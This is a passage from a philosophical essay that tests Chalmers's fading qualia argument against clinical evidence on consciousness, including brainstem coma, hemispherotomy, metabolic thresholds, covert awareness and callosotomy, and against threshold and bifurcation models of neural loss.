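Evidence from patients supports Block to a limited extent. Anton's syndrome and other forms of anosognosia suggest that a person can lose the ability to judge one of their own capacities while much of their thinking survives. A person's general good sense is therefore weak evidence that their introspection is reliable. But brain damage plausibly explains why these patients fail to correct themselves, so their cases don't show that introspection can fail this way in a brain that functions normally.

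The clinical cases therefore establish only a modest amount of error. People who reason normally can overlook the loss of as much as half their visual field and wrongly believe that their sight is intact. Patients with Anton's syndrome claim to see even though they are blind, but their ability to judge their own sight is impaired, and some of them may be having visual experiences. None of these patients is a rational person who attends to a faint experience and sincerely calls it vivid.

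A doctor could probably never identify such a patient. Doctors recognise anosognosia by comparing what people say about their abilities with what they can do, as when a woman says she can see and then walks into the furniture. Someone with Joe's condition would describe the doctor's tie correctly and have a normal visual field test. No such patient appears in the medical literature, but we would expect that whether or not Joe's condition is possible.

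## Is being conscious at all lost by degrees?

Someone who loses colour vision or half of the visual field is still conscious of other things. But on the view Chalmers opposes, the replacement scenario ends with a system that has no experience at all. Even if people always lose particular abilities gradually, they might lose consciousness as a whole in one step.

The evidence about consciousness as a whole comes from people who are missing large parts of the brain, are in a coma or are recovering from severe brain injuries. This evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence about sight, because an unconscious person cannot report anything and doctors have to infer consciousness from what patients do.

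### Missing parts of the brain

According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, people have about 86 billion neurons on average, with 16 billion (19 percent) in the cerebral cortex. Nearly all the rest, about four fifths of the total, are in the cerebellum. These figures are uncertain, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the total could be between 61 and 99 billion.

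People who lose the cerebellum remain conscious, and so do people born without one. If every neuron contributed equally to consciousness, they would be about a fifth as conscious as other people. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* reports that the outcomes of being born without a cerebellum range from early death to movement problems of varying severity. There is little information about living patients, and most have small remnants of the cerebellum, but nothing suggests that survivors are only slightly conscious.

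The cerebellum probably contributes little or nothing to consciousness. If so, its absence doesn't count against the idea that consciousness is lost gradually, because that idea concerns only the neurons that support consciousness. But the total number of neurons a person has lost would then be a poor guide to how much consciousness they have lost.

The cortex is a more plausible place to look for neurons that serve consciousness, yet people can lose half of it and remain conscious. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes remove a damaged hemisphere (hemispherectomy) or leave it in the skull but cut its connections to the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy). Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) report in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that after a hemispherotomy, patients recover at least some movement, sensation and thinking, and can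 describe their inner states.

Many of these patients are children whose damage dates from around birth, so the healthy hemisphere may have taken over some functions long before the operation. An adult case makes this explanation less likely. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who was "high-functioning" six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere following a massive stroke. Networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than in 20 healthy people, which might reflect compensation during those six years. But Colombo and colleagues also cite the Wada test, in which doctors use a drug to put one hemisphere to sleep for a few minutes. People can remain conscious during the test, which is too short for the brain to reorganise.

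Losing a hemisphere removes some of the contents of consciousness, such as sight in the opposite half of the visual field. But it does not seem to make a person half as awake. The cortex apparently has much more tissue than it needs to keep someone conscious, so the level of consciousness does not fall in proportion to the number of cortical neurons lost.

### Small lesions that cause coma

A small lesion in the brainstem can affect consciousness much more than the loss of a hemisphere. The critical area is in the tegmentum, which runs through the brainstem behind its large motor tracts. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, mapped the damage in 47 people with brainstem strokes. Nine were in coma, and seven of these had damage on both sides of the tegmentum. In four of the nine, the damage was confined to the pons, the middle section of the brainstem.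 In the other five, it affected the upper pons and the midbrain above it.

Of the 38 patients who were not in coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum and nine had only very small damage on one side of it. The lesions that caused coma overlapped most in an area containing several clusters of neurons, including the locus coeruleus and part of the raphe complex, which send chemical signals widely through the brain.

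Fischer, Boes and Demertzi (2016), in *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, compared 12 brainstem lesions that caused coma with 24 that did not. They associated coma with damage to a small region near the top of the pons, at the back and to one side. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions affected this region, compared with one of the 24 others, according to Technology Networks' *Insight into the seat of human consciousness*. In healthy people, activity in this region is linked to activity in two areas of the cortex, the anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate. Fischer and colleagues found that the connection between those two areas was disrupted in patients with disorders of consciousness.

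These results look like block loss, but they do not show that consciousness disappears when one more neuron dies, because even a small lesion kills many neurons. Both studies also classified patients only as having or not having coma, so a patient left permanently drowsy by a small lesion would count as not having coma.

The nine patients who had some damage to the tegmentum did not fall into a coma, which suggests that it has spare capacity too, perhaps because one side can compensate for the other. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* similarly says that coma results from combined injuries to a network of arousal areas, not from damage to a single cluster of neurons.

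Researchers have not found a similar spot in the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 16 cortical lesions that caused a prolonged loss of consciousness, 91 that caused a brief one and 64 that caused none. No single location was associated with losing consciousness, but lesions were more likely to cause it if they were in areas where activity usually falls when activity in the back of the brainstem rises, and rises when it falls. This suggests that damage to the cortex may cause a loss of consciousness partly through its effect on the brainstem.

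### States between coma and full consciousness

People with severe brain injuries often pass through several states as they recover, and doctors distinguish these states mainly by what patients do. Patients in a coma keep their eyes closed and can't be woken. In the vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, patients open their eyes and are awake at times, but show no sign of awareness.

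Patients in the minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness, often inconsistently. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, divide this state into two. Patients in the "plus" state follow commands, speak intelligibly, or both. Those in the "minus" state do neither, but may, for example, follow a moving object with their eyes. Patients have emerged from the minimally conscious state when they can use common objects properly or correctly answer basic yes-or-no questions about their situation.

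The standard test is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. An examiner scores the patient's hearing, vision, movement, mouth movements and speech, communication and arousal, and adds up the scores. An intermediate total need not mean an intermediate level of consciousness, because a fully conscious patient who is paralysed scores badly on movement, and one who is deaf scores badly on hearing.

The boundaries between the states are also partly conventional. Schiff, in *Recovery of consciousness after severe brain injury*, notes that even "yes" and "no" answers can be unreliable in patients who have recovered past the minimally conscious state. A patient may answer correctly in the morning and not at all in the afternoon. A doctor still has to give one diagnosis, so a change in diagnosis is not evidence that the patient's consciousness changed suddenly.

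Some evidence connects these behavioural measures with the amount of surviving brain tissue. Lutkenhoff (2015) found that patients with more shrinkage of the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the basal forebrain tended to be less responsive and less aroused. All three lie beneath the cortex, and the thalamus relays signals to the cortex from many other parts of the brain. One would expect this pattern across patients if people lose consciousness by degrees. But the pattern is an average over many people, so each of them could still have lost consciousness suddenly. The finding also relies on behaviour to measure consciousness.

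### A minimum level of brain activity

A brain scan might be a better measure. Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, used positron emission tomography (PET) to estimate how much glucose the cortex consumed. They scanned 28 healthy people and 131 patients, of whom 49 were in the unresponsive state, 65 were minimally conscious and 17 had emerged from the minimally conscious state. To compare people, they measured brain activity relative to that of head tissue outside the brain, which the injury had not affected.

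Each patient's figure is the average glucose use in the more active hemisphere. This makes sense because one hemisphere is enough for consciousness, and averaging both would make a patient with one healthy hemisphere and one dead one look severely impaired. The mean was 38 percent of normal in unresponsive patients, 56 percent in minimally conscious patients and 63 percent in those who had emerged from the minimally conscious state.

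The researchers then found that a cut-off of 41 to 42 percent of normal best separated unresponsive patients from minimally conscious ones. It correctly classified 95 percent of the minimally conscious patients and 78 percent of the unresponsive ones, or 88 percent overall. They chose the cut-off using 35 patients, and it worked about equally well in a separate group of 79. *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness*, a more recent study, also reports a cut-off of 41 percent.

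Eleven unresponsive patients were above the cut-off and so counted as mistakes. A year later, eight had recovered consciousness and the other three had died. Only one unresponsive patient below the cut-off is known to have recovered. Glucose use therefore seems to measure something that matters for consciousness and that doctors can miss at the bedside.

Stender and colleagues conclude that people regain consciousness above a "sharply defined" metabolic boundary. But their method for finding it always returns a best cut-off, whether the underlying change is sudden or gradual. The cut-off therefore does not show that consciousness changes suddenly at that point, though it may well be useful to doctors.

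Suppose that awareness rises smoothly with glucose use, from none at 20 percent of normal to full awareness at 100 percent. Suppose also that patients start to follow objects with their eyes when they reach 27.5 percent of full awareness, and that doctors never miss this sign. Glucose use would then be

20 + 0.275 × (100 − 20) = 42 percent of normal.

Every patient below 42 percent would be diagnosed as unresponsive and every patient above it as minimally conscious. The cut-off would classify everyone correctly even though awareness never jumped, because it would mark the point where awareness became strong enough to produce a visible sign.

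Glucose use overlapped between the minimally conscious and unresponsive patients, although a randomly chosen minimally conscious patient had higher use than a randomly chosen unresponsive one about 89 percent of the time. A few minimally conscious patients were within the range of healthy people. The analysis included only one scan per patient, so it could not show how awareness changed as a patient's glucose use rose. Scanning the same people repeatedly during recovery would be a much better test.

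Glucose use also measures how active neurons are, not how many have survived. It falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, even though no neurons have died. High glucose use isn't enough for consciousness either. *Mindsight* puts it at about 50 to 70 percent of normal in acute coma, which is above the proposed minimum, but earlier studies measured glucose use differently, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Stender and colleagues describe the minimum as necessary but not sufficient.

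One of their secondary results fits the evidence from lesions of the visual cortex. Minimally conscious patients who could follow objects with their eyes tended to have more active visual areas, relative to the rest of their cortex, than those who could not, though the correlation was weak (0.24). The ability to follow commands correlated more strongly (0.49) with activity in areas for hearing and language. In unresponsive patients, activity was nearly uniform across the cortex. Minimally conscious patients may therefore have some contents of consciousness and lack others, instead of having a fainter version of everything.

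### Following commands without moving

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a head injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task increased blood flow in the same brain areas as in healthy volunteers. She had apparently understood and followed the instructions, although she had given no sign of awareness at the bedside.

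To find out how common this is, Bodien and colleagues combined data from six centres on 353 adults. Each adult had a bedside examination and at least one test of whether they could follow commands with their brain activity. The tests used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp.

| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Followed commands in a brain test |
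|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, minus | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, plus | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

None of the patients in the first two rows had followed a command at the bedside, but a quarter of them did in a brain test. Among the patients whom the bedside examination classified as unconscious, one in five did.

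The real number could be much higher. In the last two rows, only 38 percent of patients passed a brain test, although they had followed commands, spoken or communicated at the bedside. The tests are demanding because patients have to concentrate on a task for several minutes. If the tests missed the same share of first-row patients who can follow commands, about half of the patients with a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state could follow them. This is only an illustration, because the two groups differ in many ways.

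Functional MRI and EEG agreed little more than chance would predict about which patients could follow commands, with a kappa of 0.02 to 0.04, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of patients with hidden responses ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centres. The researchers designed the tests to make false positives rare, and patients' alertness may have changed between tests. Still, we can be more confident that some unresponsive patients are conscious than about how many are.

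Hidden responses make behaviour a risky measure of how consciousness declines. A patient who passes one of these tests must understand language, remember an instruction and keep their attention on it. Yet they may score as low on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised as patients who experience nothing.

Judging consciousness by behaviour can also make it seem to have been lost suddenly when it hasn't been lost at all. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the pons leaves people fully conscious but able to move little more than their eyes. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, describe patients in whom the neurons controlling those last movements are also impaired. Someone who later lost these movements too would go from communicating to being completely unresponsive. A doctor who saw only their behaviour might conclude that a little more damage had ended their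 consciousness, even though there would be every reason to think they were as conscious as before.

Brain tests can't completely solve this problem. As Bayne and colleagues point out, a conscious patient may fail both kinds of test because the injury has damaged their hearing, attention or understanding of language. The same uncertainty affects the metabolic threshold, because Stender and colleagues checked it against bedside diagnoses. Some of the eleven unresponsive patients above the threshold may have been conscious when they were scanned. If so, the threshold separates conscious from unconscious people better than the published figures suggest, but it is still unclear whether each person's consciousness changes suddenly when they cross it.

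### Is the brainstem like a power supply?

Coma after a brainstem lesion may reveal little about how consciousness depends on the neurons that produce it, because the brainstem may supply something the cortex needs to work. Similarly, a power failure puts out every light in a house at once, but this doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the bulbs one at a time.

Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways structures below the cortex could make consciousness possible. The structures might cause it, as lightning can cause a forest fire. In that case something else, such as electrical stimulation, could in principle take over the role of the brainstem, just as a burning cigarette could have started the same fire. Or activity in these structures might be part of what consciousness consists of in the brain. Comparing these structures to a power supply is right only if they are causes.

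If the critical brainstem neurons only cause consciousness, a small lesion there is no counterexample to the claim that people lose consciousness by degrees as the neurons that constitute it die. If they help constitute it, losing a small part of what constitutes consciousness can remove all of it, which counts against the claim, at least for losses as large as a lesion.

Hemispherotomy comes close to being an experiment on this question. The operation leaves the disconnected hemisphere with its blood supply and billions of living neurons, but cuts off signals from the brainstem, the thalamus and the other hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues examined EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after such surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three.

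After the operation, the disconnected cortex produced large slow waves of less than two cycles per second, like those of deep sleep. The researchers also measured how steeply signal strength fell from slow to fast frequencies, since the fall is steeper in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. In a comparison with 44 healthy children, activity in the disconnected cortex resembled the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), while activity in the other hemisphere resembled wakefulness. The recordings were made about 7 to 35 months after surgery, so the change was lasting.

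The healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections with the other one, but it kept its connections with the brainstem and thalamus and showed no significant increase in slow waves. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the slow waves result mainly from losing input from below the cortex. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, cortex that receives no input or stimulation generates slow, sleep-like rhythms, and it needs steady input from deeper structures to behave as it does in a waking person.

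It is less certain that the disconnected hemisphere is unconscious, and Colombo and colleagues conclude this only provisionally. People woken from this kind of sleep sometimes report dreams, in 12 to 45 percent of cases depending on the study, and people with the genetic condition Angelman syndrome are conscious despite prominent slow waves. Even before surgery, activity in the diseased hemisphere was somewhat slower than in the healthy one.

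Brain scans have given conflicting hints. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found organised networks in the disconnected hemispheres of two children, with a pattern resembling that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report that a network typically active when people daydream or reflect remains active after the hemisphere is isolated. But this network can also remain active in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so this activity is not good evidence of experience.

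Even if the disconnected hemisphere is unconscious, deeper structures might be part of consciousness rather than only causes of it, since cortex without their input would be unconscious in either case. A better test would be to replace the missing input artificially. If electrical or chemical stimulation restored both normal waking activity and signs of experience in isolated cortex, that would be much stronger evidence that the brainstem only causes consciousness. Signs of experience would be hard to detect, however, because an isolated hemisphere cannot speak or move anything.

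Recovery from coma is some evidence that particular brainstem neurons are replaceable. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* describes an experiment in which researchers destroyed tissue in the brainstem's arousal areas but left the cortex, thalamus and basal forebrain intact. As the animals came out of coma, connections between the arousal areas and other deep structures became stronger. The surviving parts of the network had presumably begun to perform the functions of the lost ones. This is easy to understand if the lost neurons were a supply for consciousness rather than a constituent of it, although one constituent might also be able to take over from another.

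The answer may differ from one structure to another. Bayne and colleagues suggest that the brainstem's activating systems and the midline of the thalamus might be causes, because they adjust how excitable the cortex is, while parts of the thalamus that connect distant cortical areas might be constituents. This division seems reasonable. The comparison with a power supply is most convincing for the small region of the pons where lesions cause coma, and much less convincing for the thalamus.

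Setting the brainstem aside removes the clearest apparent case of consciousness being lost as a block, but it also leaves little evidence about the neurons that do constitute consciousness. People remain conscious with half of their cortex, and nobody has followed a patient whose cortex shrank steadily from there to nothing while the brainstem and thalamus stayed healthy. The closest cases are patients with severe, widespread injuries, who have usually lost tissue both in the cortex and in the brainstem or thalamus, which keep the cortex active. When such a patient becomes less responsive, damage to either or both may be the cause.

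Lutkenhoff found that patients were less responsive the more their deep brain structures had shrunk. This looks more like an old-fashioned bulb dimming as the voltage drops than like a device that keeps working normally and then switches off. But the average across patients could fall just as smoothly if each patient's consciousness switched off abruptly, at a different amount of damage.

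## Can a slow loss of neurons end in a sudden loss of ability?

A disease can kill neurons steadily without taking away an ability at a steady rate. Glaucoma can kill many cells before a standard test detects a defect, and a small lesion in the brainstem can put someone in a coma. If an ability can survive most of the damage and then fail all at once, the sudden disappearance of consciousness that Chalmers describes has a precedent in patients.

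A loss can start late and still be gradual. Suppose an ability depends on a million neurons, stays intact until 600,000 have died, and then declines evenly as the other 400,000 die. Each of those later deaths removes 1/400,000 of the ability. That is two and a half times as much as if the decline had started with the first death, but it is still tiny. So patients who stay well for years while their neurons die are evidence of reserve, or spare capacity. Whether an ability can fail suddenly depends on what happens after the reserve runs out.

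### Slow tumours and strokes

Diffuse low-grade gliomas are slow-growing brain tumours that occur mainly in young adults. *Neurological Impairment Linked with Cortico-Subcortical Infiltration of Diffuse Low-Grade Gliomas* reports that 70 to 90 percent of patients first go to a doctor because of epileptic seizures, which may remain the only symptom for years. Surgeons have removed large amounts of brain tissue along with such tumours without causing detectable lasting deficits, whereas a stroke in an area essential for speech or movement typically causes severe and permanent ones. *Neuroplasticity* reports that obvious deficits are more common with fast-growing gliomas than with slow ones.

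The usual explanation is that a slow injury gives other parts of the brain time to take over. Surgeons can observe this when they operate on the same person twice. They briefly disrupt a small area of the brain with an electric current, and if the patient stops speaking or moving, they treat the area as critical. Some areas that were critical at the first operation were no longer critical at the second. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* adds that distant areas, including some in the opposite hemisphere, take over more efficiently when a tumour grows slowly than when the damage is sudden. Animals also often do better when experimenters remove brain tissue in stages than when they remove it all at once.

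Some recoveries are too quick for the brain to have grown new connections. More than half of the patients in *Resection of Low-Grade Gliomas in the Face Area* who had facial weakness after surgery recovered in less than a week. Their brains may have started using existing but inactive connections. Most of this evidence concerns movement and speech. Sallard, Duffau and Bonnetblanc (2011) describe the closest case to a loss of awareness, a very fast recovery from neglect of one side after surgery for a slow-growing tumour.

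The comparison with stroke has a serious weakness because a tumour's size doesn't measure how many neurons have died. Gliomas spread through living tissue, and an ability may still depend on neurons inside the tumour. A stroke that looks equally large on a scan may have killed far more neurons. Timing also can't explain every difference between patients. *Comparative Analysis of Brain Coping Mechanisms in Small Left-Hemisphere Lesions* compared people whose small gliomas had caused symptoms with people whose tumours doctors had found by chance. The groups did not differ significantly in age or education, and neither the tumours' volume nor the way they grew seemed to explain why only some caused symptoms.

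If the brain does compensate for lost neurons, the small effects of small lesions are weaker evidence that losing a single neuron has a small effect. That inference assumes that an ability never improves as neurons die, which may be false in a slow disease. One neuron's death might remove 5 percent of an ability, and the brain might restore it within a week. A doctor who tested the patient once a year would miss the drop. Nobody has reported such a drop, but yearly tests could not rule it out.

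Slow growth can also create a false impression of a threshold. Low-grade gliomas tend to increase in diameter at a constant rate, so their volume increases faster and faster. A spherical tumour invades about 10 cubic centimetres of new tissue as it grows from 2 to 3 centimetres across, and about 32 as it grows from 4 to 5. A patient who gets worse at an increasing rate may be losing neurons at an increasing rate.

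### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease is the standard example of reserve. It kills neurons deep in the brain that supply dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement. The surviving neurons and the cells they signal to seem to compensate, so patients usually notice trouble with movement only after many of the neurons have died.

The symptoms of Parkinson's disease appear late, but they usually develop gradually. A patient may first notice a slight tremor or stiffness on one side of the body, which then gets worse over several years. The disease is therefore evidence against a loss that is proportional from the start, but not evidence for block loss. The evidence is also mainly about movement, and a person can lose control of a movement without losing any experience.

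### One centimetre of corpus callosum

The strongest clinical hint of a threshold comes from surgery on the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million fibres that connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. After a complete cut, patients typically cannot name an object in their left hand, because the right hemisphere feels the object but the left controls speech.

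One patient's surgeon had to stop early to avoid complications, and left about a centimetre of fibres in the splenium, the back part of the corpus callosum. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared this patient, BT, with three people whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. They expected BT's hemispheres to share visual information but not information from touch. The table shows how often each patient succeeded when one hemisphere received the information and the other had to respond.

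| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appeared on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT did as well on these tasks as a person with an intact corpus callosum might. Brain scans were consistent with his behaviour. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured functional connectivity, or how closely activity in different areas rises and falls together. Functional connectivity between the hemispheres remained widespread in patients with some fibres left, but a complete cut severely disrupted it.

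Bekir and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which a small remnant of fibres is enough but a still smaller one is not. But their results could be explained without a sharp threshold. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, only one fewer than BT. The researchers counted this as chance because they assumed a guessing patient would be right one time in five. If the patients did not know which objects to expect, guessing would rarely succeed, and NR's score would be good evidence that some information was crossing. Other patients with only part of the splenium left have had selective deficits, so intermediate cases exist. One of these patients may have had a smaller remnant than BT, and doctors tested another within six months of surgery, when that patient's brain may have had less time to adapt.

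The gap between BT and the other patients is also large when counted in fibres. If his remaining centimetre held only 4 percent of the corpus callosum, it would contain 10 million fibres. No patient in the study shows what happens between 10 million and none.

Which fibres remain may matter as much as how many. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that cuts at the back of the corpus callosum caused obvious problems in earlier patients, while cuts confined to the front caused problems that only special tests detected. BT's surgeon may have spared a particularly important centimetre of the corpus callosum.

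The brain may also have rerouted signals through it. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that researchers saw signs of unusual routes running from the front of BT's brain to the back. One of the researchers, Michael Miller, suspects that this reorganisation happens in the first year after surgery. BT was not tested until six years after his operation, so it is unclear whether he ever had a deficit. Recovery is not inevitable. In another group of 22 people, surgery greatly reduced connectivity between the hemispheres, and the few whom researchers followed for several years showed no sign of regaining it.

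These patients lose the ability to share information between hemispheres, which is not the same as losing experience. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, yet she could use that hand to show where someone had touched it. Her right hemisphere may have felt the touch. Fernandez reports that Miller has asked whether unified consciousness is all-or-nothing, and the question remains open.

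### A minimum number of working parts

Redundancy could produce a steep loss in a simple way. Imagine that an ability needs at least 50 working units out of 100, and that each unit survives with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the ability survives is the chance that at least 50 units do:

P = Σ C(100, j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ, adding up the terms from j = 50 to j = 100.

Here C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from 100. The probability that the ability survives is about 98 percent when p is 0.6, 54 percent when p is 0.5 and 3 percent when p is 0.4. The ability therefore nearly always survives damage that kills 40 percent of the units, but is nearly always lost when the damage kills 60 percent.

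The transition narrows as the number of units grows, because chance variation becomes a smaller share of the total. With 10,000 units, the probability that at least 5,000 work falls from 98 percent to 2 percent as p drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

These percentages describe a group of patients, or one patient's chances before the damage occurs. For any individual in this model, the ability is intact with 50 units and gone with 49. The model assumes this sudden loss and doesn't explain it, so it can't be evidence that real abilities work this way.

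The same arithmetic can also describe a graded loss. Suppose that sight consists of a thousand small patches, each with 100 separate units. When p is 0.5, about 540 patches still work. A person would lose sight one patch at a time, mostly during the middle stage of the disease. But the intermediate levels of sensitivity found in glaucoma are hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing threshold, even within a single patch.

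### A network that keeps itself going

Sudden loss does not have to be built into the rules. Neurons that excite one another can sustain activity that none of them could sustain alone, and such activity can collapse when the excitation becomes slightly too weak. Let x be the activity of a group of neurons and w the strength of their mutual excitation. A simple equation for how activity changes over time is

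dx/dt = −x + wx²/(1 + x²).

The first term makes activity die away. The second is the boost the neurons give one another, which is negligible when activity is low and levels off when it is high. Activity is steady when the two terms cancel. This happens at x = 0 and wherever x² − wx + 1 = 0, which gives

x = (w ± √(w² − 4))/2.

The larger value is a stable active state. The smaller one is a tipping point, above which activity climbs to the active state and below which it dies out. When w is 3, the active state is 2.62 and the tipping point is 0.38. As w falls, the two values move towards each other and meet at 1 when w is 2. When w is below 2, the square root has no real value, so the only steady state left is zero.

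Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation. In a bifurcation, a small, smooth change in a system's conditions makes a stable state disappear or changes its character. If w starts at 3 and falls in proportion to the number of neurons lost, the results are as follows.

| Neurons lost | w | Active state | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 2.26 | 0.44 |
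| 20% | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 2.10 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 33% | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| 34% | 1.98 | none | none |

With a million neurons, the active state disappears when the 333,334th neuron dies. That neuron is no different from the others, and its death has this effect only because 333,333 died before it.

Even here, most of the decline is gradual. Activity falls by 62 percent before the collapse, which removes the remaining 38 percent. A network that starts closer to the point of collapse loses more when it collapses. If w starts at 2.05, the collapse removes 80 percent of the original activity, but it happens when only 2.4 percent of the neurons have died. So in this equation, a network that can lose many neurons before collapsing can't also lose almost all of its activity in the collapse. Other equations can allow both, for instance if an ability stays near its maximum until activity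 is quite low.

Computer models of the whole brain include bifurcations like this one. *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) describes several, including a saddle-node bifurcation. Researchers have most often explored a different type, in which steady but noisy activity switches to self-sustaining oscillation. The models also need careful tuning to put them near a transition. They show that simulated brains can change state abruptly, but they don't establish that patients' brains do so as neurons die.

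### Continuous laws and abrupt changes

*Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* (2024) argues that Chalmers's fading qualia argument wrongly assumes that experience would have to change gradually if neurons were replaced gradually. Philosophers often assume that an abrupt change in something can result only from an abrupt change in what it depends on. The paper accepts this for the moment-to-moment behaviour of a system that obeys continuous equations. But such a system usually spends most of its time in or near its stable states, and these are often what we want to describe. An infinitesimal change in conditions can alter them abruptly, in what is called a bifurcation.

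Chalmers anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. He replied that when small changes have large effects, those effects still pass through intermediate values. He added that such effects generally result from many gradual ones, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity."

Both sides are right about part of the equation. Chalmers is right that activity changes continuously. After neuron 333,334 dies, activity hardly changes at first, because the two terms nearly cancel, and then it falls through every intermediate value rather than jumping from 1 to 0. If one unit of time in the equation is 10 milliseconds, the whole fall takes about half a minute, although activity drops from 0.8 to 0.1 in about a tenth of a second. Random fluctuations in a real brain would probably start the fall earlier. At any fixed moment, activity also depends continuously on w.

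Chalmers's footnote is wrong, however, about where activity finally settles. This value depends on w, and it jumps from 1 to 0 even though everything in the equation is continuous. Even if Chalmers replaced the neuron a few molecules at a time, each intermediate system would still settle either at 0 or at 1 or above.

The argument against fading depends on Joe, the halfway person who misjudges his own experience. If experience followed x, a Joe with x between 1 and 0 would exist for only a moment. It is much easier to believe that someone is wrong about their experience for a tenth of a second than for a whole basketball game. But a person at w = 2.1 would have about half the original activity and could stay that way indefinitely. If that person's experience were half as vivid, they would be in Joe's position. The bifurcation therefore helps Chalmers's opponent only if experience stays rich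 until close to the collapse.

The equation also doesn't apply directly to the replacement scenario. Dead neurons weaken mutual excitation, but Chalmers's chips would preserve it, so neural activity would never reach the tipping point. An opponent would need to explain why experience itself has a stable state that depends on what the parts are made of. The objection shows that sudden disappearance doesn't require a discontinuity in the basic laws, but not that experience has the dynamics to disappear this way.

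Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, offers two simpler counterexamples. The frequency of light varies continuously, but light can knock an electron out of a metal only if its frequency is above a threshold. If a vase hangs from a rope and someone cuts the rope one fibre at a time, the rope eventually breaks and the vase smashes. The first is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because an electron released just above the threshold has almost no kinetic energy, and that energy rises smoothly from zero as the frequency increases.

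The rope is a better example. Each cut shifts some of the load to the remaining fibres, until one more cut overloads them and they break in quick succession. A rope does not stay half broken under a load too heavy for it, just as the network does not stay half active. Chalmers could still correctly point out that the fibres stretch and that the vase passes through every height as it falls.

Aides also asks why laws about consciousness should resemble the laws of physics, since Chalmers believes that nobody could predict consciousness from physics alone. Chalmers's best answer is that every fundamental law we know is continuous in this way, so we should expect the same of others. This is a fairly weak reason if laws connecting brains with experience would be unlike all the laws we have observed.

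### Does perception start all at once?

Some neuroscientists think conscious perception works much like the network in the equation. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. Many supporters of the theory also think this sharing begins abruptly, in an event they call ignition, when activity becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

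In the equation, a stimulus gives the resting network a push. When w is 3, a push of 0.37 dies out, but a push of 0.39 sends activity up to 2.62. A person might therefore see one flash of light and miss another that is nearly identical.

People who lose neurons would not necessarily lose conscious perception abruptly, because the tipping point rises as neurons die, so the network needs a stronger push. Suppose that everyday stimuli give pushes spread evenly between 0 and 1. A healthy network would respond to 62 percent of them. That share would fall to 46 percent with 20 percent of neurons lost, 27 percent with 30 percent lost, and about 10 percent with 33 percent lost. Each perception would be all-or-nothing, but the ability to perceive would fade almost to zero before the active state disappeared.

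The result depends on how strong the stimuli are. If their strength ranged up to 2, the damaged network would still respond to about half of them just before the collapse, and to none after it. So even if ignition is real, whether the ability ends gradually or suddenly depends on facts about the network and its surroundings that the theory does not specify.

The evidence for ignition is mixed. When people rate how clearly they saw a briefly flashed word, their ratings sometimes cluster near "not seen" and "clearly seen", as they would if perception were all-or-nothing. In other experiments, such as the one that produced the Perceptual Awareness Scale, people also report intermediate levels of clarity. The task may affect the result, since someone may recognise a word all at once but see a patch of colour more or less clearly. A person can also choose a middle rating because they saw some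 letters of a word fully and others not at all.

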